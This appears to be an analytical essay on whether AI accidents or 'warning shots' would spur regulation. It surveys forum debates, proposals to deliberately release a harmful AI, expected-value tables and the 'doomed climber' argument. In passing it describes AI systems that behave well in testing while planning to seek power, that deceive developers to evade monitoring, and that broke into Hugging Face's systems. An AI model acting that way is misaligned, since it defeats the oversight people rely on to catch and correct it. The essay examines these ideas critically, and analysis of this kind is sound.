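One commenter pointed out that a catastrophe leaves humanity weaker for some time, and so less able to deal with the next threat. stecas agreed that this was one of the more important things missing from the model, and added that the Second World War was largely a consequence of the First World War and a global depression. This example is awkward for the original argument, because the First World War also inspired the League of Nations, which was meant to prevent another war, and a worse war followed.

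The model's result could reverse if endurable disasters made terminal ones even slightly more likely. In the worked example, the average endurable disaster lowers the terminal rate by only about 0.0003 a year, because just 37% of disasters have any effect and each of those lowers it by 0.0008. If each endurable disaster also weakened humanity and so raised the terminal rate by 0.0004, more disasters would mean earlier extinction. Nobody can measure such small effects, so we can't tell from the model alone whether real disasters would help.

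The same commenter argued that convincing all of humanity is often unnecessary. A small group of experts may be enough, and experts can respond to arguments without living through a catastrophe. stecas called this a good point too. The argument seems strongest for problems such as pandemic preparedness, where specialists can do much of the work if they have the money. Restricting AI would mean stopping companies from building something profitable, which a few worried experts can't do alone. But they can persuade officials and prepare the proposals officials would need after an accident. The commenter also suggested "practice" catastrophes, which might start preparations before most people saw the need for them.

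Another commenter doubted that COVID-19 would make the world safer, because a surge of interest in infectious diseases could lead more scientists to do dangerous experiments, and some of the pathogens might escape. stecas thought this risk was unlikely to outweigh the benefits of better vaccines, supply chains and preparation. This factual disagreement has a close parallel in AI, where alarm about an accident could lead governments to fund more research on the most dangerous systems.

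Someone else defended the post by comparing endurable disasters to live vaccines, which expose the body to a mild form of a disease to protect it from a worse one. The comparison helps explain why the idea isn't absurd. But doctors test a vaccine on many people before offering it to the public, and they know roughly how large a dose to give, while nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI disasters.

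### Proposals to cause a warning shot

A few people have gone further than stecas. Chessen's 2023 essay *We Need To Build Doomsday AI* calls for deliberately building a dangerous AI as a warning. In 2026, a new contributor to an AI safety forum asked whether releasing a disruptive model on purpose, as an artificial warning shot, could do more good than harm. The contributor called this a crazy idea that they had not fully thought through, and listed costs as well as benefits.

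Chessen's essay makes a proposal, while the forum poster asks a question and expresses doubt about the answer. Neither text shows that people who worry about AI commonly want to cause a disaster. Both ideas go beyond allowing accidents and would need much stronger support than the inspiring-disasters model can give. In that model, disasters happen by chance, and an endurable one never turns into a terminal one. Someone who released a harmful system would be responsible for its victims and would have to know in advance that other people could stop it.

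### Why an early warning is better than a late one

Carlsmith thinks warning shots should come early, while systems are easier to control and there is more time to respond, which might seem to support such proposals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught. If the first serious warning came only shortly before highly capable systems arrived, there might be time to recall a product but not to solve the underlying problem.

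Carlsmith counts misbehaviour in a laboratory as a warning shot. He expects that researchers may put a lot of effort into triggering power-seeking tendencies in AI systems, but only in contained environments that they are confident they can control. Such tests can provide the early evidence he wants without exposing the public to an accident.

Carlsmith's claim also comes with the condition "other things equal", which doesn't hold when someone deliberately causes an accident. Doing so harms people and usually involves deception, and if the deception were discovered, people might trust warnings about AI less. He compares only an early warning with a late one, whereas someone deciding whether to cause an accident has to consider all their other options, including running tests, publishing the results and waiting for failures that nobody arranged.

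Early accidents may also fail to show the most serious problem. Carlsmith is especially worried about systems that behave well during testing while planning to seek power after release. To do this, a system has to understand itself, the people testing it and the difference between testing and release. A weak system can't do that, so an accident involving one would reveal little about this kind of deception. A system that can do it would provide better evidence but would also be harder to control, so there may be no system whose accident would be both safe and informative.

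Even when people notice a problem, they may fix only its symptoms. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and the programme went on to land people on the Moon. AI developers have no comparable understanding of why their systems misbehave, so they usually retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. On this view, engineers would learn much less from an early AI accident than NASA's engineers did from the Apollo fire, but the accident might still help by persuading governments to stop AI development until engineers understand these systems better.

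This is the strongest argument for an early accident, and Carlsmith gives it some support. He thinks that sufficiently frightening failures could lead to bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times. But he also thinks that some companies and governments might push ahead after clear warnings, because they doubt the danger or want the profits. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s. He notes that AI accidents might be more sudden and easier to trace to their cause, so governments might respond faster to them.

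### An expected-value example

Consequentialists can combine these considerations by estimating expected value, multiplying how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that causing a small AI accident has a 10% chance of leading to action that lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. It also has a 15% chance of backfiring, for instance by speeding up an arms race, and raising the risk by the same amount. Otherwise it makes no lasting difference. The calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

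| Outcome | Chance | Change in extinction risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful action | 10% | Down one percentage point | +8 million |
| Backfire | 15% | Up one percentage point | −12 million |
| No lasting effect | 75% | None | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **Up 0.05 percentage points on average** | **−4 million** |

The accident would cause a net expected loss of 4 million lives, before counting anyone it killed directly. If it killed 1,000 people, the total would be −4,001,000. If the chances of success and backfire were reversed, the total would be +3,999,000. It seems strange that 1,000 deaths hardly affect the result, and this is one reason why many people distrust this kind of calculation. When the two possible changes in risk are equally large, the sign of the total depends on whether success is more likely than backfire.

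The direct deaths would matter only if the accident were almost exactly as likely to succeed as to backfire. In this example, a change of one percentage point in extinction risk is worth 80 million lives, so a difference of about one in 80,000 between the chances of success and backfire would outweigh 1,000 deaths. Nobody can predict politics that precisely. Someone who feels sure that an accident's benefits would outweigh its harms is mostly confident that people would react well. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that an accident could speed up the race if each developer believed its own system was safer than its rivals'.

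The sizes of the effects matter as well as their chances. If useful action would lower the risk by two percentage points while a backfire would still raise it by one, the original chances would give a gain of 4 million lives instead of a loss. Someone could accept that a backfire is more likely than success and still defend the accident by arguing that success would achieve much more. They would have to explain why a small accident would produce such a large improvement, and why an equally large backfire isn't possible.

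If extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives, reducing the risk of it becomes far more valuable, and increasing that risk becomes worse by the same factor. Counting future generations therefore makes it more important to know whether an accident would reduce the risk, but does not make it more likely that it would.

A positive total would not be enough to justify the accident, because there might be a better option. Suppose that, with the chances swapped, the accident would save nearly 4 million lives on net in expectation. An open demonstration with a 7% chance of the same success and a 1% chance of the same backfire would save 4.8 million, and the demonstration itself would kill nobody. It is less than half as likely to succeed as the accident, but its total is higher because it rarely backfires.

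## The argument that preventing small accidents makes the large one worse

Most work on AI safety tries to stop accidents. If a small accident could help prevent a catastrophe, some of this work might do more harm than good. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue for a version of this conclusion in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), assuming that AI threatens humanity's existence. They present the argument as a puzzle in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

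### The doomed climber

Suppose you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it would not stop her from falling eventually. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls from much higher up, she will die. It seems clear that you shouldn't give her the chalk.

The argument about AI rests on three similar assumptions: a serious failure is inevitable, the harm will be worse the more powerful the system is when it first fails, and safety measures let systems become more powerful before they first fail. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne add a principle they call common decency, that you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things go worse. From these premises it follows that we should not provide the safety measures.

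A more cautious version of the argument requires only that the failure itself be certain. A climber might land on pillows after a long fall or on spikes after a short one, but on average we would expect the longer fall to be worse.

They define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They think other definitions could work, but that the choice is delicate. On this definition, even the early failure that the argument prefers would be one of the worst industrial disasters in history, so the argument gives little direct support for tolerating a few minor accidents.

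They also don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later. Maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but most people think air travel is worth the occasional crash. The three philosophers would worry more if engineers were working towards an aircraft that could carry millions of people.

### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

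Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply. Optimists, who deny that failure is inevitable, have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait for the first disaster gives systems more time to become powerful. The philosophers see three obstacles to the optimists' reply, and raise them against the other two as well.

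The obstacle they call Bottlenecking is that every safety measure relies at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch. The Perfection Barrier is that a powerful system can do great damage at random, but near-perfect safety requires very fine control. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Optimists might answer that more capable AI will also be better at making AI safe. The philosophers' reply, Equilibrium Fluctuation, is that even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes outweigh safety by chance, and a short lapse does more harm when systems are more powerful.

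The long-run risk of failure depends on whether safety keeps improving. In a hypothetical example, a constant 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% risk over a century. If the annual risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. But if human error keeps the annual risk from falling below 0.1%, the chance of failure within a thousand years is at least 63%. So Bottlenecking makes failure close to inevitable only over very long periods, during which people might also decide to stop using such systems.

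Mitigators accept that failures will happen but try to limit the damage, and so reject the assumption that more power means more harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. A rock thrown into a pond makes ripples that are very hard to smooth out, and some harm, such as death, cannot be undone at all.

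They also argue that mitigation can make the date of the first failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if the potential damage grows faster and faster. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage rises to 125 units.

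However, they concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm from those that still happen. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a great idea overall. This concession matters because many real safeguards resemble the handles. Software that monitors an AI agent and can shut it down may encourage a company to use more powerful agents, but it also limits how much harm a failing agent can do.

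Holists think it is a mistake to judge safety measures only by how they affect the first failure. Some of them expect people to learn more from a worse failure. Others think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Another version of holism is for people who think the catastrophe will happen whatever we do. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be much bigger because it will hit the town, but of course you should still save the village.

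Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne agree about the village but doubt that AI is similar. They argue that we can't be sure a catastrophe is coming, and that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. They add that if AI seems safe, it may attract more investment and become dangerous sooner.

### Testing the assumptions

The village example shows that a small first failure is better than a large one only if it replaces the large one or makes it less likely. If the climber gets up after each fall and climbs again, keeping the chalk from her just adds broken bones to the fatal fall that comes later. So the argument depends on a fourth, unstated assumption, that the early failure will work as a warning shot or at least slow development down.

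Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people would give humanity a 10% chance of stopping in time, and that extinction would otherwise be certain. A safety measure that prevented that disaster would still be the better choice if it had more than a 10% chance of also preventing extinction. Someone who opposes the measure has to believe both that people will respond well to disasters and that safety research will achieve very little.

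The philosophers' main reply to Holists who expect people to learn from failure is that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This assumes that one climb has no effect on the next, which these Holists deny. In a footnote, the philosophers consider an opponent who thinks that a severe first failure would end all climbing forever, while a mild one would not. They call this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no knock-down argument against it. Anyone who thinks only a large accident could bring about a ban should take this opponent seriously, because on that view a mild early failure could waste a chance to get one.

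Some safety measures do lead to more powerful systems, as the argument assumes. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, arguably made AI reliable enough to sell. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that solving "legible" problems, the ones that executives and officials understand, brings a system's release forward, because these decision-makers probably won't allow the release until those problems are solved. That leaves less time to solve the problems they can't see.

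One commenter distrusted any argument that a clear improvement is bad because of how other people will respond to it. The reply was that building more capable AI also does harm partly through other people's decisions, such as releasing it too early. The post also considers the objection that researchers may need to work on visible problems first to learn how to solve hidden ones. It concludes that the most valuable work is making hidden problems visible. That conclusion supports publishing evidence of danger, but not leaving known faults in place until they hurt someone.

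The assumption fails completely for one safety measure, which is to stop building more powerful systems. The obvious way to help a doomed climber is to get her to come down. Halting development would keep systems less powerful and might prevent the failure altogether, so failure is inevitable only if nobody halts. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support. Their argument therefore applies only to safety work that makes it possible to build more powerful systems.

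But not every ban would halt AI development. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if governments banned only the deployment of AI, investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. Companies might then suddenly release much more powerful systems, which would probably be more dangerous than systems people had gradually tested in the real world.

### Why a ban might need an accident

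In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "cultural plateau" for a ban on dangerous AI research. The ban would have to be worldwide and last for thousands of years. Governments might enforce it by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or by controlling the specialised chips used to train large models.

They see three obstacles. First, people don't agree that AI is an existential threat. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said there was no emergency yet, only "a line on a graph". Second, governments and companies are strongly tempted to build more capable systems. Third, even if all of them agreed that the risk was too high, each would gain from continuing while the others stopped, because the developer gets the rewards while everyone shares the risk.

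The three philosophers think these obstacles could be overcome without an accident. People might reach a ban through public debate, as they did with the abolition of slavery, or AI systems might persuade humanity to stop. But an accident could help by convincing people that the danger is real and by creating a Schelling point, an option that everyone settles on because it stands out. If a particular ability caused the accident, for instance, governments might all see that they could ban that ability. Such a ban would be easier to agree on than a general one, but it might leave other dangerous research untouched.

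They expect larger accidents to be more persuasive but less likely. To be persuaded, people would have to blame the AI system rather than a human mistake, and believe that engineers could not easily fix the fault. A near accident might be enough. They mention that someone might fake an accident to win a ban, but they don't recommend it.

A thought experiment called the Crucial Scenario illustrates how preventing accidents could do harm. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the city would have been destroyed in 2030, which might have led to a ban.

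The scenario supports the argument only if nobody takes the events of 2030 seriously. But a system that nearly destroyed a city would be a spectacular near miss, and the three philosophers think near misses can lead to bans. Near misses may persuade fewer people than real disasters, but anyone who concludes that the city had to be destroyed should first ask whether the company could have shown the public what it had prevented.

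We can estimate the trade-off with the philosophers' own method, which treats humanity's four ways of surviving as layers of protection and multiplies together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If preventing accidents lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%, the chance of destruction rises to 7.5%. But if the same work also raises the chance that people can detect and disable dangerous systems from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction falls to 6%, slightly below where it started. These numbers are only illustrative, but Sterri and Skjelbred think that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones, which is a reason to expect the second effect.

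When campaigners use an accident, the three philosophers want them to hold the whole AI industry responsible rather than a few bad actors. This makes sense if the accident came from methods that every company uses. But if one company had been unusually careless, blaming the whole industry would mislead people, and the other companies would have good reason to say so.

### Letting automation provoke a backlash

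Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accident leveraging would work, apart from their ethical objection to it. They share the worries that an accident could be too mild or too severe to help, and that a warning shot may never come. They also think campaigners will struggle to use an accident convincingly if they did nothing to prevent it.

Instead, they propose using the anger that automation could cause. If AI replaced workers quickly, many people would lose their jobs before they could retrain, and others might not retrain because they expected AI to take the next job too. Trade unions would then have a reason to demand limits on AI, and small businesses that could not compete might too. A government can dismiss a malfunction as a glitch more easily than it can dismiss mass unemployment.

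The change would have to be fast. If it were gradual, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain". They therefore suggest that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

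They acknowledge that unemployment among the highly educated could leave more people with the skills and the motive to misuse AI. They also acknowledge that economic chaos could bring authoritarian governments to power or raise tensions between countries, which would make a global ban harder to achieve and could increase the risk of nuclear war. But they argue that slowing automation is probably not feasible, because it is hard to build a coalition against AI before workers feel threatened.

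Sterri and Skjelbred prefer the automation strategy to accident leveraging on moral grounds because companies may normally replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, partly because automation makes nearly everyone richer in the long run. This defends the company better than it defends the campaigner. An employer who automates a warehouse doesn't need the workers to suffer and can support generous unemployment benefits, whereas a campaigner who opposes those benefits to make workers angry is relying on their suffering. Accident leveraging, as its proponents describe it, involves no such act, since they deny that they favour causing or allowing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred also admit that the automation strategy may have to stay secret to work.

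In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. Usually it only delays automation. The Luddites fought against textile machinery in England but did not stop it. The closest thing to an exception they mention is New Jersey, where a law they trace to worries about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

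They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders. If European workers won a ban on AI development, companies in the United States and China could keep developing it, and their economies would probably grow faster as a result. Unemployed Americans have little influence over Chinese policy. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate internationally, but this would require automation to affect many countries at about the same time.

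The more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI becomes to remove. Faster automation might therefore both increase support for a ban and make a ban less practical. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't know which effect would be stronger. Since the harm to workers would come first and the ban might never follow, this uncertainty is a strong reason not to deliberately speed up automation.

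### Releasing systems early to learn from them

Some AI companies also argue that society should meet problems early, but they draw a different conclusion. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems instead of keeping them secret until a very powerful one is ready. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), the company argued that gradual releases give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it while the stakes are still fairly low. It added that it might change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

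OpenAI explained its view more fully in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). The company had once thought of AGI as a sudden leap and had treated weak systems with great caution as practice for it. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

Iterative deployment differs from wanting an accident. A company that follows the policy sincerely will test each system, fix the faults it finds and be pleased if nobody gets hurt, which would be a failure for someone trying to provoke an accident. Iterative deployment can also teach people things that don't involve harm, such as how students use chatbots or which safeguards users find so annoying that they switch them off.

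Iterative release still exposes the public to risks that the company has chosen for them, and companies have other reasons to like it. Sterri and Skjelbred note that AI developers probably need to keep launching products to show investors that their money will pay off. A company that cared only about revenue might release the same systems on the same dates, so a company's response to a known fault is better evidence of its motives than its release schedule. A company that delays the release or warns its customers is trying to learn without hurting people, but calling the policy "iterative" does not excuse one that releases the system and hides the fault.

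Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would also worry that a policy of careful public release may make an eventual accident worse, because each successful release funds a more powerful system. Defenders of the policy can answer that they are choosing many small accidents over one large one. That answer is weaker if serious failures happen before release. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI, so careful public release could not have kept the stakes low.

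### Duties to report incidents

A developer who knows about a danger also has legal duties, but these mostly apply after something has gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

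Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will be stricter about timing. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they know, or have good reason to believe, that it has happened. A large developer that fails to report one could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

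Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that the Act's definition of a serious incident almost always requires harm to have already occurred. They contrast this with international health rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die, and with aviation, where authorities also investigate near misses.

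A company that finds a deadly fault and waits may therefore have no incident to report until someone gets hurt. Other parts of the California law could still apply. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and no developer covered by the law may make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An executive who privately expected a disaster while assuring the public that everything was under control could break that rule, unless the assurance was reasonable and made in good faith.

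These laws also do little to turn a near miss into a public warning. If an AI system came close to destroying a city, officials might learn about it within days while the public heard nothing. CalMatters (2025) reports that Californians cannot get the contents of incident reports through public records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor, and companies may be able to remove anything they call a trade secret. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary, but it will not identify the companies.

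## Whether an AI accident would bring the regulation its advocates want

A widely publicized accident may still change nothing. Anyone who would cause or tolerate a small AI disaster to prevent a larger one has to predict how governments will react, and there is plenty of evidence about how they have reacted to unplanned disasters.

### Disasters and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy change requires officials to notice a problem, specialists to have a workable proposal and the political mood to favour action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster can open one by making officials notice a problem, but it doesn't supply a workable proposal or a majority for it. Kingdon also thought that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has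 to confirm an existing worry or be one of several similar events.

Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and mainly affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at about the same time, which gives the companies and agencies that usually control an issue less time to agree on a reassuring account. An AI near miss that a company reports confidentially to a state office does not meet this last condition.

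Birkland's work on American disasters suggests that a disaster's effect on policy depends less on the amount of damage than on who is ready to make use of the event. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for measures to reduce the danger. Hurricanes were often more destructive, but no comparable group existed, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, because rival bills were already waiting.

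The thalidomide disaster is perhaps the clearest example of an accident helping advocates win regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and in 1961 he introduced a bill meant mainly to lower prices. By the early summer of 1962, opponents had removed much of it. Then, in July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. The drug had caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children in other countries. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

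The best-known rule in the new law made companies prove that a drug works before they sell it. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it wasn't safe, and companies had been obliged to show safety since 1938. Congress passed the rule that Kefauver's staff had ready, though it wasn't the obvious lesson of the disaster, and dropped the price controls that Kefauver had wanted most. An AI accident could similarly rescue a failing bill, but the campaigners who drafted it might lose the part they cared about. The story also helped Kefauver because a regulator had already done her job, so Americans could see what regulation had spared them by looking at the countries where it had failed.

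COVID-19 is harder to classify. It caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and stecas expected it to make governments much better prepared. Governments have made some preparations. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although the United States had already left the negotiations. But most countries have done surprisingly little of the cheaper work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air.

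Yudkowsky and Soares point to a more specific failure on If Anyone Builds It. The COVID-19 pandemic did not end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some biosecurity experts already worried about this research before the pandemic, and a ban would cause fairly little disruption because few scientists do the riskiest work. Experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the research. In August 2025 it was continuing almost without restriction around the world. The US government seemed ready to stop funding it, but there was little international coordination, and they suspect the issue has become harder to deal with because it is now partisan.

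As a warning shot, COVID-19 was a partial success for people who wanted better defences, because it led to a treaty and money for vaccines, but it was close to a failure for those who wanted to stop the most dangerous research. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI are in the second group's position, and what they want to stop is far more profitable than gain-of-function research.

A shock can also lead a government to race instead of regulate. Americans had heard about Soviet hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles without much alarm before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed it as a lump of iron that nearly anyone could have put up, but the public was frightened. To compete with the Soviet Union, Congress passed a law within a year that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science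 Foundation had tripled. Sputnik is one of the best examples of a single event making a government act, even though it injured nobody.

### Working out what happened

Elmore thinks the usual result of an AI disaster would be confusion. She imagines an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead. Several thousand people die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, some don't believe the explanation, and others are arguing about end-of-life care. The next such event frightens people less because they think they have heard it before.

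Elmore argues that an event works as a warning shot when it gives people information they already knew would confirm the danger, when they can recognise it quickly, and when it points to something they should do next. Her own example is ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to believe that a machine that could hold a conversation would mean superhuman AI was coming in her lifetime. Within months of seeing one, she had left her job in another field to start campaigning. Most people who tried ChatGPT around then did not draw that conclusion. She therefore wants campaigners to teach a general view of the danger rather than particular scenarios, because people who have learned one scenario may not recognise a different one.

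Elmore's case may prove less than she thinks. Americans in 1962 were horrified by thalidomide without understanding pharmacology. Doctors had traced the birth defects to the drug before the story broke, so nobody had to wait for an explanation. If investigators could trace an AI disaster to its cause as quickly, the public might need less preparation than she expects. People would still need some idea of what to demand, though, and they would think of "make this product safer" before "stop building superintelligence".

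A series of outages in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to trace a cause. Between 11 and 17 November, they hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the outages had drawn attention to AI. But the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

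AI was indirectly connected to the National Security Agency's outage. AI systems had found many flaws in existing software, and organisations were hurrying to repair them, which can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on this kind of work. People could fairly describe it as disruption caused by AI or as a side effect of using AI to make software safer. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they suggest different policies.

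The outages also show that people can suspect AI without good evidence. That suspicion might help a campaigner who only wants a law, since legislators respond to what they believe happened. But a law based on a mistaken diagnosis is easy to attack once investigators report their findings, and the policy window may close before they do. Someone who caused an accident on purpose would know the true cause but could not reveal it, and would have to hope that investigators reached the intended wrong conclusion.

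### Reactions that make things worse

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated a 12% chance that a warning shot would ever happen. He defined a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001, at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, and widely blamed on AI. He also estimated what a warning shot in 2023 would do in a hypothetical world where AGI would arrive in 2050 with only a 1% chance of a good outcome. He gave an 85% chance that it would have no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make things a lot worse, and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better.

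Bensinger therefore put the total chance of a major effect at 15%, with 12 of those 15 points for the worse. His figure of 80% is the chance that a major effect, if one occurred, would be for the worse. It can be misremembered as an 80% chance that a warning shot would do harm. He thought by far the most likely result was that little would change, and he stressed that his numbers were unstable guesses.

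He gave several reasons for pessimism. The strictest rules would probably come from the most careful countries and slow the most careful researchers, leaving the reckless ones ahead. A government might ban private AI work and then build the same systems itself. Researchers who resented clumsy regulation might turn against the whole subject of AI safety. A frightened public might conclude that AI is powerful and that their country needs more of it. The general argument behind these reasons is that a good outcome requires people to get many separate things right, and a disaster can fix only one of them, how afraid people are. If a shock changes the other things more or less at random, it will make them worse more often than better.

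One reader objected that a warning shot is specific and useful evidence, and shouldn't be treated as random. Bensinger agreed that it isn't random but thought its larger effects might still go in unexpected directions.

Bensinger's numbers also make a weaker case against warning shots than his conclusion suggests. If the chance of a good outcome is only 1%, a bad reaction can't lower it by more than one percentage point. A 12% chance of losing that whole point is an average loss of 0.12 points. A 3% chance of improvement would offset that loss if the improvement raised the chance of a good outcome to 5%. So someone as pessimistic as Bensinger could think that a warning shot would probably make things worse, if it did anything, and still expect it to help on average. Bensinger accepted that desperate people may sometimes have to gamble, but he could imagine only modest improvements from a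 warning shot, and only if it was a purely accidental disaster that came decades before AGI. He had more hope for an excellent podcast that AI researchers listened to. He wasn't planning to make a warning shot happen, and he "would strongly advise that others not do so either".

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI company might use a disaster to argue for more AI. Suppose a terrorist kills a large part of the population with a biological weapon that an AI system helped design. The company could say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that it must quickly build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into ignoring its safeguards, the company could say that a more intelligent system would have recognized the trick. Both arguments would be persuasive because they would be partly true.

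Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It offers one precedent for a small disaster leading to a large and barely related policy. After the September 11 attacks, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. If Anyone Builds It suggests that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way to win a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments were ready to act. The example isn't encouraging for anyone who wants good policy from a crisis. Officials who want a national programme to build superintelligence first could prepare just as thoroughly, and they would probably have more money.

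### Accidents as vaccines

Yampolskiy thinks accidents may make people calmer about AI. He has collected examples of AI failures from throughout the field's history and found that they match what the systems can do. A spell checker misspells a word, for example, and a game-playing program loses a game it should have drawn. In a 2024 interview (the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared such accidents to vaccines, which make the body a little ill so that it can cope with a serious disease later. If an AI accident killed 12 people, he expected others to point out that everyone else was still alive and that "12 people is less than smoking kills". He thought research would continue and people would take the accident as confirmation that AI isn't very dangerous.

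The comparison with vaccines has a history in psychology. In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether people could build up resistance to persuasion. They used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some participants read weak arguments against one of these beliefs, with replies. Others read only arguments in its favour, or nothing at all. A few days later, everyone read a strong attack on the belief. Those who had read the weak arguments and replies changed their minds least.

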